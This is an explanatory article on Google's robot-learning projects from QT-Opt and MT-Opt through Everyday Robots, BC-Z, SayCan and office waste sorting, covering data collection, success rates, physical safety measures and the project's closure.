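The gap was even larger in simulation. With 60 virtual robots supplying data, QT-Opt reached 95% and the 2016 method reached 55%. Even with 1,000 robots, the 2016 method reached only 85%. Kalashnikov and colleagues attribute the gap to the older method treating every recorded step as equally important, while QT-Opt concentrates on decisions that strongly affect the reward, such as when to close the gripper.

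The bins in the test that produced the 96% figure may have held few objects. *QT-Opt* does not give the number, but *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (2018), a follow-up in which each arm also made 102 attempts, used 5 or 6 unfamiliar objects per bin. If the original test did the same, its 714 attempts involved only about 40 objects.

QT-Opt's advantage was much smaller when the arm had to empty a crowded bin. Over 30 attempts, it succeeded 76% of the time, removing about 23 of the 28 objects on average, compared with about 22 for the 2016 method. It cleared the whole bin in two of the five trials, and the older method in one. QT-Opt was well ahead after 20 attempts, but judging by the percentages, only about half of its last ten succeeded. By then, the remaining objects were mostly small, and one, a little black lock, often got stuck in a corner and caused several failures in a row.

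### What the fresh grasps added

The last 28,000 grasps raised success from 87% to 96%. To collect them, the team first trained a policy entirely on old data, then ran it on the seven arms and continued training with a mixture of old and new attempts. The share of new data rose from 1% to 50% over the first million updates, to keep the network from overfitting to the first few new attempts.

The 28,000 fresh grasps added less than 5% to the data but raised the success rate from 87% to 96%. Going from 320,000 to 580,000 off-policy grasps had also added nine percentage points, raising success from 78% to 87%. The fresh grasps produced the same gain with about a tenth as many attempts, even though they were less varied.

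Kalashnikov and colleagues think the fresh data helped because it exposed the policy's mistakes. If the network overrates a move, the arm tries it and fails, and the failure goes into the training data. This explanation is plausible, but the policy also received extra training during this stage. The researchers did not give another policy the same extra training on old data, so they cannot say how much of the gain came from the new grasps.

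Bodnar and colleagues later trained QT-Opt for a different robot, using nearly 560,000 recorded attempts and no new data. In each of five rounds, seven robots each had six attempts to clear a bin of six objects. They succeeded in 70% of the 210 attempts. This shows that the method could work on other hardware, but the result is not directly comparable with the original 87% because the robots, objects and test all differed.

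### Pushing, regrasping and failing

The arms learned several tactics that nobody had programmed. They separated blocks before lifting one and knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up. In a crowded bin, they felt among the objects until the fingers held one firmly. If an object began to slip, the gripper could open, move and take hold again.

Kalashnikov and colleagues measured two of these skills. In the first test, the arm faced a puzzle of interlocking blocks that was too wide for the gripper until a block came loose. QT-Opt picked up a block in 19 of 24 attempts, and the 2016 method did so in 13 of 24. The 2016 method could not plan a push but still often broke up the puzzle, presumably because failed grasps also knock blocks apart.

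In the second test, a person pushed a tennis ball away the first time it was between the arm's fingers, so the arm had to detect the movement and follow the ball. QT-Opt succeeded in 28 of 38 attempts, and the 2016 method in 4 of 25. QT-Opt's advantage was clearer in reacting to a moving object than in pushing objects, at least in these small tests.

Many of the failures in the main test involved a soft toy octopus. The arm would lift it by one leg and end the attempt, and the toy would slip out as the arm kept rising. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that requiring a higher lift before the attempt could end would have exposed these weak grips during training.

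Small round objects rolled into the corners of the bin, where the gripper often could not reach them because the software limited its motion to keep it from hitting the walls. In dense clutter, the arm sometimes kept opening and closing its gripper among the objects without settling on one. This often ended in a successful grasp but took a long time.

The reward also discouraged rough handling only when it caused a grasp to fail or take longer. In the tests by Bodnar and colleagues, four gripper fingers came off during QT-Opt's 210 attempts. The researchers also tested policies that estimated a range of outcomes for each move and gave more weight to the bad ones. Three such policies lost only one finger between them, and the best succeeded in 87.6% of its attempts. They caution that the number of broken fingers is too small to be statistically significant.

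## More tasks and unattended running, 2018 to 2021

QT-Opt needed four months and more than half a million attempts to learn one skill. At that pace, seven arms would need over 30 years to learn a hundred skills one after another. Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *MT-Opt*, tried to reduce the time and attempts needed per skill by having seven arms of the same type practise 12 tasks together, so that an attempt at one task could help train the others.

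In eight of the tasks, the arm had to lift either any object or a particular one, such as a plastic carrot, sausage or milk carton. In the other four, it had to put down an object it was already holding, either anywhere on a divided plate or in a particular section of it.

Each arm worked over two bins joined by a motorised hinge. The objects started in the right bin, and magnets held a plate in the left one. Once the arms could lift and place objects in general, each usually tried a random lifting task and then a random placing task, so a successful lift left it holding an object to place. The bins then shuffled the objects and tipped them back to the right. Without the hinge, a person would have had to clear the plate, because opening the gripper was no longer enough to reset the scene.

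### Teaching software to recognise success

The before-and-after pictures from the earlier projects could show that an arm had lifted something, but not whether the object was, for example, a carrot. Kalashnikov and colleagues replaced that test with a success detector, a neural network that uses pictures taken at the end of an attempt to estimate the probability that a given task is complete.

To define a new task, a person filmed examples of the outcome, without showing how to reach it. For placing, the videos came in pairs, one with something on the plate and one without. Some failures were near misses, such as an object lying beside the plate. The person changed the lighting, objects and background between pairs so that the network would not rely on irrelevant details. Filming took about 30 minutes per task and required no technical knowledge.

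The videos only produced a first version of the detector. Once the arms started practising, they met situations the videos had not covered, so people labelled more of the final images and retrained the detector until it was reliable. This came to about 5,000 labelled images per task, or 60,000 for all 12, although software could infer some labels from others. For example, an arm that had lifted a carrot had succeeded at lifting any object and failed at lifting a banana. MT-Opt was therefore not fully self-supervised, but people supplied only about one label for every 13 episodes.

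The detector used three cameras, because people often could not tell from a single view whether the arm had succeeded. The policy still used only the camera over the arm's shoulder.

Kalashnikov and colleagues tested the detector on images from a robot whose data they had left out of training. It missed between 0% and 10% of successes, depending on the task, and wrongly accepted at most 2% of failures. Accepting even a small share of failures matters when successes are rare. The test images for lifting a banana included 510 successes and 5,745 failures. If the detector accepted 1% of those failures, it would add about 57 false successes to roughly 500 real ones, so about one recorded success in ten would be wrong.

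The detector also scored only how the scene looked at the end, so an arm that slammed a carrot onto the plate would have received the same reward as one that set it down gently.

### Using one attempt for several tasks

If the software tells an arm to lift the carrot but the arm lifts the banana, MT-Opt runs the detectors for all the lifting tasks on the final pictures. It then stores the episode several times, as a failure for lifting the carrot, a success for lifting the banana and a success for lifting anything. Kalashnikov and colleagues call this task impersonation. It works because their training method, adapted from QT-Opt, can learn from off-policy data.

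They shared lifting attempts only with other lifting tasks, and placing attempts only with other placing tasks. Every lifting attempt is an uninformative failure at placing, and several hundred thousand of them would outweigh the few thousand placing attempts that show how an object ends up in the wrong section of the plate.

The data was also uneven. About 635,000 of the 800,000 episodes were attempts to lift any object, while most of the other tasks had between 4,000 and 11,000 each. The software therefore stored each task's successes and failures separately. During training, it drew equally from every task and kept the ratio of successes to failures constant, so it reused some rare successes many times.

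To see which of these measures helped, the researchers trained several policies on the same recorded data and tested each one 100 times per task on the real arms. The table groups the results and shows each group's average, calculated from the published scores.

| Success rate | Lift anything | Lift the carrot | Lift one of six other objects | Place on the plate (four tasks) | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
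| QT-Opt, a separate network for each task | 88% | 71% | 2% | not tested | not comparable |
| One network, no sharing or balancing | 94% | 41% | 13% | 42% | 32% |
| One network, balanced, no sharing | 85% | 72% | 41% | 65% | 55% |
| One network, balanced, everything shared | 95% | 75% | 32% | 13% | 35% |
| MT-Opt: balanced, shared among similar tasks | 89% | 70% | 44% | 70% | 58% |

*MT-Opt* reports an average success rate of 14% for QT-Opt, but that figure counts the four placing tasks as zeros. The researchers could not run QT-Opt on those tasks because placing requires a separate policy to lift the object first. On the eight lifting tasks alone, QT-Opt averaged 21% and MT-Opt 53%. MT-Opt's whole advantage came from the six objects with little data. For the carrot, which had 80,000 attempts of its own, a separate network did just as well as MT-Opt.

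Balancing the data mattered more than sharing it. With balanced data, sharing among similar tasks raised the average success rate only from 55% to 58%, which could be partly chance. Sharing everything made performance much worse, and success at placing fell to 13%.

Learning more tasks also seems to have made the network better at lifting and placing. A network trained on the same recorded episodes, but only to lift anything and place anywhere, succeeded at 82% of lifts and 63% of placements. The 12-task network succeeded at 89% and 85%. Perhaps learning to tell a carrot from a banana also helps a network locate objects.

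### Starting with the easy tasks

The arms began with two crude scripts. One lowered the gripper at a random place, closed it and lifted. It succeeded about 10% of the time. The other released an object at a random spot above the left bin, and succeeded 47% of the time because the plate was large. The learned policies took over data collection once they beat the scripts. Ibarz and colleagues suggest waiting until a learned policy succeeds more than 20% of the time before using it to collect data, since a worse one produces almost only failures.

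The easy task of lifting any object supplied the first successes for harder tasks, such as lifting a sausage, because the object lifted was sometimes the right one. The arms made 5,400 attempts to lift the sausage specifically, and 800 succeeded. Attempts to lift any object produced another 11,200 sausage lifts by accident.

The failures were useful too. Kalashnikov and colleagues trained one network on all 12,000 successful sausage lifts and the 4,600 failures from attempts aimed at the sausage, and it lifted the sausage in 3% of attempts. MT-Opt used the same successes but could also draw on up to 740,000 failures from other lifts, and it reached 39%. Many of these failures were good grasps of the wrong object, which is the mistake a sausage-lifting policy most needs to avoid. However, MT-Opt's network was also learning 11 other tasks, so the extra failures may not explain the whole improvement.

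The team then added two tasks involving cloth, which the arms had never handled. In less than a day, the seven arms made 11,000 attempts to pick up a cloth and 3,000 to cover an object with it, starting with the existing lifting and placing policies. After training on these attempts along with all the older data, the policy picked up the cloth 70% of the time and covered the object 44% of the time. A network trained on the cloth attempts alone succeeded 33% and 5% of the time. Another 16,000 attempts raised the success rates to 92% and 79%.

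These two new tasks took thousands of attempts rather than hundreds of thousands, which is the strongest evidence that MT-Opt reduced the data needed to learn additional skills. But both still involved only picking up or putting down objects within reach of a fixed arm. The method also required tasks that software could check from a final image and that hinged bins could undo.

### Seven arms and one operator

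An MT-Opt episode took about 25 seconds, including the reset, so seven arms could record about 23,000 a day. At that rate, they would have collected all 800,000 episodes in 35 days, but the project took 16 months.

The COVID-19 pandemic accounts for part of the gap because it interrupted the work. The team later set up the robots in a different laboratory. Google Research's figure of 57 days on seven robots implies that the arms were running for about an eighth of the 16 months. Kalashnikov and colleagues write that the robots ran as close to 24 hours a day, seven days a week, as the team could manage, but this evidently describes the periods of data collection, which had long breaks between them.

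Ibarz and colleagues report that one operator was enough for the QT-Opt project's seven arms, which ran day and night, but other people also helped keep such fleets going. *MT-Opt* thanks five people for supporting its robot operations and two more for improving the mechanism that reset the bins.

Ibarz and colleagues describe the main task as lengthening the time between failures. Each time a person had to step in, the team needed to find the underlying cause and add a safeguard or backup so that the same fault would not stop the arms again. They don't list the faults they fixed or say how often the operator intervened, so readers can't work out how much human labour 1,000 episodes required.

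Ibarz and colleagues describe some of the problems that can stop an arm. It may damage itself in a collision and lose part of its range of motion. It may also throw an object out of reach, which leaves it with less to practise on. This loss is hard to detect in software because a bin of nine objects looks much like a bin of ten. They had no general way to detect such a loss or to teach a robot to avoid it.

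How a policy handles objects affects how often people have to step in. Bodnar and colleagues tested a policy that favoured moves with a chance of a very good outcome, even if they might go badly. It often hit the bin and the objects hard, breaking gripper fingers and throwing objects out of the bin.

If a fault needed a person at night or at a weekend, the arm presumably stayed idle until someone came in.

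### Catching bad data

An arm that keeps running but records useless data can be worse than one that stops, because nobody may notice for weeks. Ibarz and colleagues found that the ceiling lights in their laboratory had been switching off automatically for part of the night. The arms kept grasping, and their cameras recorded images too dark to use.

The researchers found the problem by reviewing samples of the recordings. They recommend doing this regularly, along with automatic sanity checks. They also advise training policies on new data while the robots are still collecting it. If a camera or a label is wrong, the policy may perform badly, and the team can fix the fault before it affects months of work.

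Running at night still helped, because the arms collected data under more kinds of lighting than they would have in office hours. A policy trained only on daytime data may do badly when tested after sunset if the room has windows.

### Limits on how the arm moves

Software could reject candidate moves that left the space above the bin or brought the arm into contact with something in the software's geometric model. It could also limit the arm's speed, which would make any remaining collisions gentler but each attempt slower.

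When Kalashnikov and colleagues tested QT-Opt, they found that the workspace limits put some objects in the corners out of reach. During training, an attempt to grasp such an object goes into the data as a failure, so the network may learn to ignore objects in corners even if a later set-up makes them reachable.

A geometric model covers the arm and the bin, but not the objects, which move around and come in unknown shapes. The wrist force sensor can stop the arm when it hits an object, but this complicates learning. If the policy commands a 10 cm move and the sensor stops it after 3 cm, the record pairs a 10 cm command with the result of a 3 cm move, so the network has to learn that some moves end early.

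### Why a bin is a forgiving place to practise

These simple limits work well largely because the robot grasps from above in a bin. The gripper always points straight down, so it never has to reach sideways under a shelf or around an obstacle. The permitted space is also convex, so a straight-line move between any two points in it stays inside and cannot hit a wall.

The objects matter too, because a dropped sponge does no harm, unlike a dropped glass of water. Ibarz and colleagues note that experiments like these used objects that a robot could handle safely, and sometimes arms that yielded slightly on contact.

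Stopping is also nearly always safe for an arm working in a bin, because the arm stays where it is even if it freezes halfway through a grasp. A walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over, so its software needs some way to recover. The same safeguards may not be enough for a robot that walks, carries liquids or works near people.

### Smoother exploration and learning to recover

A robot has to try moves that its current policy would not choose, usually by adding random noise to its commands. If the noise at each step is independent, the robot may jerk back and forth, which can damage its motors and gearboxes. Ibarz and colleagues describe smoothing the motion by filtering out rapid changes, choosing noise that drifts gradually from one step to the next, or lowering the reward for jerky motion. These methods all worked well for them, but some needed manual tuning or examples of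 smooth motion. Heavy smoothing could also keep a robot from discovering that a quick correction is useful.

A generator that produces a regular stepping motion worked better for the legged robots. The neural network only adjusts this motion, for instance to change speed or direction. This rules out many damaging gaits from the start, but an engineer has to know roughly what the right motion looks like, which is easier for walking than for picking up an unfamiliar object.

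Another approach is to switch to a different policy when the robot is in danger. In one walking experiment, a learned Q-function predicted when the robot was about to fall, and a separate recovery policy then took over and tried to keep it upright. The robot learned to walk and to recover at the same time, and it fell far less often during training. But it had to spend some of its practice on recovery, and the method only works if it recognises danger early enough. Hand-written checks for danger are an alternative, but they often need careful tuning and many sensors.

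Engineers can also build safety into the training objective. They can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot does something unsafe, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. If it is too small, the robot will still take unsafe actions, and if it is too large, the robot may learn to do very little. Ibarz and colleagues preferred fixed limits, such as a maximum tilt for a walking robot's body. These limits have no effect on training while the robot stays within them, so engineers don't have to balance them against the reward. Very strict limits still slow learning, because the robot can't try enough different movements.

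Grasping policies can also become too cautious. The cautious policies that Bodnar and colleagues tested were easier on the gripper's fingers, but with a paper cup sleeve, which was hard to grasp, they often kept moving the gripper to find a better position and never closed it. In simulation, one very cautious policy tended to end attempts immediately because doing nothing carried no penalty.

None of these measures guarantees safe behaviour in a new situation. Ibarz and colleagues trained and extensively tested their walking robots in simulations with varied physics and random pushes before running them on hardware. Occasionally a robot that had passed every test still misbehaved in the real world. Simple monitors then shut it down if it was about to hit itself, drew too much power or accelerated too sharply. An emergency shutdown prevents further damage, but somebody may have to restart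 the robot.

### Worn fingers and changed robots

Robot arms wear out even without accidents. Ibarz and colleagues found that the best policy from the 2016 project was sensitive to wear on the gripper's fingers. Its success rate fell by 5% after as few as 800 grasps on one robot. At MT-Opt's pace, an arm makes 800 attempts in less than six hours.

Wear this fast can distort a comparison between policies. If a team tests one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, the second may look worse only because the fingers are more worn. Ibarz and colleagues recommend controlled A/B tests, for example by switching the robot back and forth between the two policies so that both face the same conditions.

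Legged robots can change even more. In extreme cases, a walking policy stopped working within a few weeks because the robot's motors and joints no longer responded as they had during training.

In *Never Stop Learning* (2020), Julian, Swanson and colleagues changed a robot and its surroundings to see how well an old grasping policy would still work. They used the QT-Opt policy that had reached 96% grasp success and tested it mostly on six difficult objects, which it grasped 86% of the time.

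The policy worked as well as before after many modest changes, such as adding household lamps, changing the bin floor to a different plain colour, or shifting the gripper 5 cm to the side. The researchers then made the changes more severe until performance dropped. They shifted the gripper by 10 cm, or fitted an extension that made it 1 cm longer, narrower and stiffer. They shone a halogen lamp across the bin, glued a checkerboard to its floor, and filled it with transparent bottles.

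To adapt the policy to each change, they had it make up to 800 grasp attempts under the new conditions, then continued QT-Opt's training from the existing network. Half the training examples came from the new attempts and half from the original data. The table shows success rates before and after this extra training, for different numbers of new attempts.

| Change | Before | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
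|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 1 cm longer | 75% | 93% | 67% | 80% | 51% | 90% | 69% |
| Gripper shifted 10 cm | 43% | 73% | 50% | 60% | 56% | 91% | 98% |
| Halogen lamp | 32% | 23% | 16% | 52% | 44% | 58% | 63% |
| Checkerboard floor | 50% | 67% | 48% | 71% | 47% | 89% | 90% |
| Transparent bottles | 49% | 46% | 43% | 65% | 65% | 58% | 66% |
| No change | 86% | 98% | 81% | 84% | 78% | 93% | 89% |

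The shifted gripper is the most impressive case. With 800 new attempts, success rose from 43% to 98%, while a new network trained on the same 800 attempts reached only 37%. Julian and colleagues put 100 attempts at about an hour of robot time, so the adaptation needed about eight hours of new data instead of months. (This pace also works out to 36 seconds per grasp, which supports the guess that QT-Opt's 800 hours refer to seven arms running together.)

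The results for the longer gripper are less reassuring. Success rose to 93% after 25 new attempts, fell to 51% after 200, and ended at 69% after 800, below where it had started. Each score comes from as few as 50 grasps, so chance could explain swings of ten points or more, but it is very unlikely to explain a drop from 93% to 51%, so the retraining itself must have been erratic. Julian and colleagues base the improvements they highlight on the best of the six results for each change. A team could identify the best policy only by testing all six on the robot.

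A laboratory that changes its grippers can therefore save a lot of time by starting from an old policy, if it has kept the original data. It still has to test the retrained policy on the changed robot, because collecting more data did not reliably produce a better policy.

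## Everyday Robots puts the fleet in offices, 2016 to 2023

Google bought several robotics companies in 2013, according to Robotics 24/7's *Everyday Robots Moves Out of Alphabet X*. In late 2015, a number of their teams moved to X, which tries to turn speculative technology into businesses. Hans Peter Brøndmo (2017), in *Inside Robotics at X*, says their goal there was to find products with clear customers. He was running his own robotics project at X but would not yet say what it was.

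The arm farms had shown that robots could practise alone if engineers arranged the room around them, but Brøndmo's team wanted a robot that could work in rooms as they were. In *Introducing the Everyday Robot Project*, Brøndmo (2019) describes the aim as a robot that could do a range of useful jobs in homes and offices. He argues that engineers have to teach such a robot rather than program it task by task, because everyday places do not follow simple rules.

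The robot had one arm on a wheeled base, with cameras in its head. Like the KUKA arms used for QT-Opt, the arm had seven joints and a two-finger gripper. The team fitted it with a squeegee for cleaning tables.

By November 2021, more than 100 prototypes were working around the team's offices, according to *Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab* (Brøndmo, 2021). They wiped café tables after lunch, sorted waste, opened meeting-room doors and pushed in chairs. The project then left X to become a separate subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and planned to try its robots on more Google campuses in the San Francisco Bay Area.

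### Useful work and useful data

Recordings of a robot wiping tables can help train a policy, but a good cleaner is not necessarily a good source of data. It may gather data slowly, since a café table needs wiping once after lunch, while each of Google's 2016 arms made about 270 grasp attempts an hour. A good cleaner also succeeds nearly every time, and Bodnar and colleagues found that QT-Opt learned badly from the records of a policy that succeeded 89% of the time.

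In his posts, Brøndmo reports how well the robots sorted waste, but not how many tables they wiped, how many rooms they tidied or how often a person had to help. Morris (2023) adds in *Alphabet’s layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria* that the robots helped keep conference rooms clean during the pandemic. The robots evidently did real work, but these accounts don't show whether they saved people more time than it took to look after them.

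Much of the data behind the project's published research came from sessions set up to collect it. Operators controlled robots working at tables of household objects or in a mock kitchen that copied a real one. The office buildings were more useful for teaching robots to open doors, because their meeting rooms had many different doors.

Brøndmo claims that robot learning became much faster. In 2016, he writes, learning a simple grasp with a 75% success rate took the equivalent of four months on one robot. That roughly matches the 3,000 robot-hours Levine reported, or 125 days of continuous running. By 2021, he says, one robot could learn to open doors with a 90% success rate in less than a day of real-world practice, thanks largely to simulation.

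Brøndmo gives no details of the door experiment, and the comparison is unfair. The 2016 arms had to grasp unfamiliar objects of many shapes. In a door-opening experiment that Google and Everyday Robots did publish, the robot held its arm still and only had to drive and steer its base to push the door open. That experiment also used 12,000 real demonstrations, which would have taken one robot more than 33 hours even at ten seconds each, so he must have had a different experiment in mind or counted the time differently.

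### People, unfamiliar objects and a moving base

Nobody walks through the workspace of an arm working over a bin. But in an office, as Brøndmo points out, people wander while looking at their phones, stop suddenly to chat, or turn towards the refrigerator. Chairs and coffee cups appear, move and disappear in ways that make sense to the staff but that a robot can't easily predict.

The fixed workspace limits of the arm farms work less well for mobile robots in offices. The space within the arm's reach moves with the base, and a person may walk into it at any time. Stopping can also cause trouble, because a robot that freezes in a doorway blocks it.

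The robot also sees its task from a slightly different place each time. When researchers tested the door-opening policy, they started the robot at a random position within a 25 cm square, because a policy that worked from only one spot would be useless in a corridor.

An office also does not reset itself as a bin does, because an opened door stays open and a wiped table stays clean. For some of the table-top work, researchers dealt with this by choosing the next task at random and usually starting it from the arrangement the last one had left.

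### What the public accounts say about safety

The most specific safety measures were for sessions in which people recorded demonstrations. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) had an operator stand behind each robot and watch it directly. The operator could take over at any time by squeezing a switch on a handheld controller, and the robot responded to the controller ten times a second. In manual mode, the robot stayed still unless the operator moved it.

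In the door tests, the operator recorded a failure if the robot's base or any part of its arm other than the gripper hit something, but this rule did not prevent collisions.

Accounts of the robots working around the offices are much less specific. X's *Everyday Robots* describes cameras and other sensors that let the robot find its way and work safely among people who "show up unexpectedly". The website element14 Community describes a playpen-like area where people supervised close to 30 robots sorting waste.

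The company also kept its robots inside Alphabet's buildings, and in October 2022 its policy lead and its general counsel wrote that it was far from using them elsewhere (Bayes and Jenkins, 2022). They described working with Google's Responsible Innovation team on fairness, accountability, safety and privacy, but did not describe any technical measures.

None of these accounts explains how the robots detected people or how close they would come to them. They also don't give a maximum speed, a limit on the arm's force, or the number of people supervising the robots in a café. The robots may well have had all these safeguards, but an outsider can't tell how much safety depended on the robot's own limits and how much on a person standing nearby.

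### Recording demonstrations for 100 tasks

People also collected training data by steering the robots through tasks. For *BC-Z*, seven operators used 12 robots to record 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks over five months. Each robot stood at a table with 6 to 15 household objects. An operator held two virtual-reality controllers. A headset plugged into the robot's computer tracked the controllers' positions, and the gripper copied the movements of the operator's hand. The tasks included placing a bottle in a bowl, wiping a tray and pushing a bowl across the table.

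Jang and colleagues collected the data in two stages. Operators first recorded 11,108 complete demonstrations, which the researchers used to train a policy by imitation. Then the robot attempted each task with the latest policy while an operator watched. If the robot was about to fail or do something unsafe, the operator briefly took over, corrected the mistake and handed control back. This produced another 14,769 episodes. The researchers retrained the policy as the data grew and put 16 versions on the robots in all.

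The corrections address compounding errors in imitation learning because a person shows the policy how to recover from its own mistakes. In one comparison on eight tasks, a policy trained only on complete demonstrations succeeded 23% of the time. A policy trained on the same number of episodes, half of them corrected attempts, succeeded 47% of the time.

The policy received each task as a written command, which a language model converted into a list of numbers. Commands with similar meanings produced similar numbers, so the policy had some chance of following a command it had never seen. Jang and colleagues tested this on 28 new tasks, most of which combined objects that had never appeared together in training. The policy succeeded 38% of the time with one irrelevant object on the table and 32% with four or five.

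The paper's main result is a 44% success rate on 24 unseen tasks, but this leaves out the tasks at which the robot never succeeded. The policy succeeded only 40% of the time on a group of 21 tasks it had trained on, so new commands were not its main problem. Its most common failure was to reach the right object and then go wrong in the last centimetre, by not closing the gripper, not letting go, or dropping the object just beside its target.

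Training on many tasks together helped greatly. A policy trained only on the 1,000 demonstrations of placing a bottle in a ceramic bowl succeeded at that task 5% of the time, compared with 52% for a policy trained on all 100 tasks. The 1,000 demonstrations weren't enough on their own because the objects, backgrounds and robots varied. In simulation, 37 demonstrations were enough for 97% success when nothing varied, but 40 gave only 56% when the objects started in random positions.

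Data from human operators also had faults. Operators sometimes pressed the wrong button and recorded a failure as a success, so the researchers built a tool for finding and relabelling such episodes. When operators chose their own tasks, they tended to pick the easiest one for the objects in front of them. The policy could then learn to infer the task from the scene instead of following the command, so software chose the tasks at random.

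Jang and colleagues also recorded 18,726 videos of people doing the tasks by hand, which a person could do five to seven times faster than with a robot. But the policy succeeded only 4% of the time when the researchers gave it a few such videos of a new task instead of a written command.

For the door-opening experiment, 13 operators used 30 robots to record the 12,000 demonstrations in 24 meeting rooms. Operators also recorded 36,000 demonstrations with a virtual robot in simulation, and the researchers used a neural network to make the simulated images look more realistic. The resulting policy opened the training doors in 87% of 480 attempts and four unfamiliar doors in 94% of 80 attempts. Four doors are too few to show that the policy did better on new doors, but it had clearly not just memorised the training doors.

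### SayCan: choosing which skill to use

A robot with a policy for picking up a sponge still needs a way to determine that a spilled drink calls for one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) used a large language model to make that connection. Its system, SayCan, gave an Everyday Robots machine a list of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge", and chose among them one step at a time.

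A language model alone tends to suggest things the robot can't do. Asked for help with a spill, it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one. SayCan therefore gives each skill two scores. The language model estimates how likely the skill is to be the right next step for the instruction. A value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning, estimates how likely the skill is to succeed given what the camera sees. Roboticists call this estimate an affordance, meaning what the surroundings allow the robot to do. SayCan multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the highest product.

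Suppose someone reports a spill and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the language model gives 0.5 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.4 to "find a sponge". The value function gives them 0.1 and 0.9, because the robot can't pick up what it can't see. The products are 0.05 and 0.36, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan then adds that step to the language model's prompt and scores all the skills again, until the best next step is "done".

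Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to requests that needed ten or more steps. In the mock kitchen where the robot's skills had been trained, SayCan chose a correct sequence for 84% of them, and the robot completed 74%. Without the value function, SayCan chose a correct sequence for 67%.

In the real office kitchen, SayCan still planned correctly 81% of the time, but the robot completed only 60% of the instructions. Ahn and colleagues consider this reasonably good generalisation. But the mock kitchen was a copy of the real one, and most of the loss was in carrying out the plans rather than making them. The robot might have done worse in a kitchen that looked different.

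The robot's skills also limited what a better language model could achieve. In a separate test with drawers, SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot completed a third of them.

### Why teleoperation displaced practice

Ahn and colleagues could choose between two kinds of policy to carry out SayCan's skills. One learned by imitation, following *BC-Z*, and the other by reinforcement learning in a simulator, following *MT-Opt*. They report that the imitation policies succeeded more often "at the current stage" of data collection. SayCan used reinforcement learning mainly to supply the value functions.

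A comparison of the two methods' data suggests why demonstrations were attractive:

| | MT-Opt | BC-Z |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 7 fixed arms | 12 robots at tables |
| Source of episodes | the arms' own attempts | operators, later correcting a policy |
| Training tasks | 12 | 100 |
| Episodes | 800,000 | 25,877 |
| Robot time | 9,600 hours | 125 hours |
| Success on training tasks | 58% | 40%, on 21 of the tasks |

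BC-Z covered eight times as many tasks with about 1.3% of the robot time. Its success rate was lower, and the two sets of tasks differed, so the table doesn't show which method would do better with equal resources. The 125 hours average only about ten per robot over five months, so they probably exclude setup, testing and discarded attempts.

Demonstrations also avoided the problems that had limited self-practice to grasping objects from a bin. A person can perform a new task on the first day, reset the scene between episodes and stop the robot before it breaks something.

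Labelling had also become harder to automate. For SayCan, three people watched a video of each attempt and judged whether the robot had carried out the command. The attempt counted as a success if at least two of them said it had. A robot that practises alone saves people less time if they still have to judge every attempt.

The drawback is that data collection again depends on the number of operators. One person could supervise seven arms practising on their own all night, but each robot in BC-Z needed an operator whenever it was recording. Google still relied on demonstrations for its next models. RT-1 (2022) was a single network trained on a larger collection of demonstrations from Everyday Robots machines. RT-2 (2023) combined robot demonstrations with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, so that the robot could respond to objects and words missing from the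 demonstrations.

Other parts of the project still used self-practice. SayCan's reinforcement-learning policies practised in simulation, and the waste-sorting robots kept learning from their own attempts in real offices.

### Three explanations for the closure

Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts on 20 January 2023, and Everyday Robots was one of the few whole projects it disbanded. The company had more than 200 employees, according to Wessling (2023), in *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs*, who draws on reporting by WIRED. A spokesperson said that part of the team and some of the technology would move to Google Research. X describes the same event as a graduation, in which the project joined DeepMind's robotics work. (Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind that April, which may explain the different destinations.)

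The simplest explanation for the closure is cost. Morris describes it as part of wider cost-cutting at Google, where some employees also had to share desks. Everyday Robots had a large staff and more than 100 custom-built robots, but no product on sale after seven years. Less than four months before the closure, Bayes and Jenkins had written that even using the robots outside Alphabet was a long way off.

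A former employee gave WIRED another reason, which Wessling relays: the team could not decide whether it was doing advanced research or building a commercial product. Brøndmo's posts fit this account. In 2017 he wrote about finding customers, but in 2019 he expected useful robots to be years away. The two goals call for different choices, since a product must do a few jobs reliably, while research benefits from trying many jobs that mostly fail.

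The team also disagreed about method. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* summarises a September 2024 WIRED essay in which Brøndmo recalls that some researchers wanted to combine learning with hand-written instructions to get results sooner. Others, including Google co-founder Larry Page, wanted the robot to learn tasks from start to finish.

Brøndmo argues that such work needs more patience than investors usually have. He now believes that robots will need data from "many, many thousands, maybe even millions" of robots working in the real world to learn whole tasks, beyond a few narrow ones. If he is right, a fleet of 100 was far too small, and a few more years of funding at the same scale would not have been enough.

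Brøndmo ran the project, so he has a reason to blame impatience rather than the project's direction. His explanation is still compatible with the other two, because a project that needs many years and has no agreed product is easy to cut when money is short. His estimate of the number of robots is more doubtful, because he assumes that robots must gather the data. Generalist's half a million hours of recordings came from people wearing sensors. A fleet of 100 robots, each recording eight hours every day, would need about 20 months to match that.

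## Two years of learning to sort office waste, to 2023

Google and Everyday Robots relied increasingly on demonstrations, but they also ran one large experiment in which mobile robots learned from their own attempts. Over two years, the robots practised moving rubbish that people had put in the wrong bin to the right one. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reported the results a few months after Alphabet closed Everyday Robots.

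The robots practised in a laboratory and in three working office buildings. The final policy sorted 84% of the misplaced items in the laboratory. In the offices, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 39% to 53%.

### Moving one item at a time

Each waste station had separate bins for recycling (cans and bottles), compost (paper cups and napkins) and landfill (snack wrappers). The robot used a map to drive to a station, and the learned policy controlled it once it was in front of the bins.

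Each episode covered one item. The robot earned a reward of 1 if it picked up a misplaced item, moved it to the correct bin and ended the episode. Otherwise it earned 0, even if it picked up a correctly sorted item and put it back.

This rule meant the robot needed a memory. A camera image of the gripper holding a paper cup over the compost bin looks the same whether the cup came from the landfill bin or the compost bin, but only the first case earns a reward. Herzog and colleagues therefore gave the network the images from the last six steps, which covered about six seconds.

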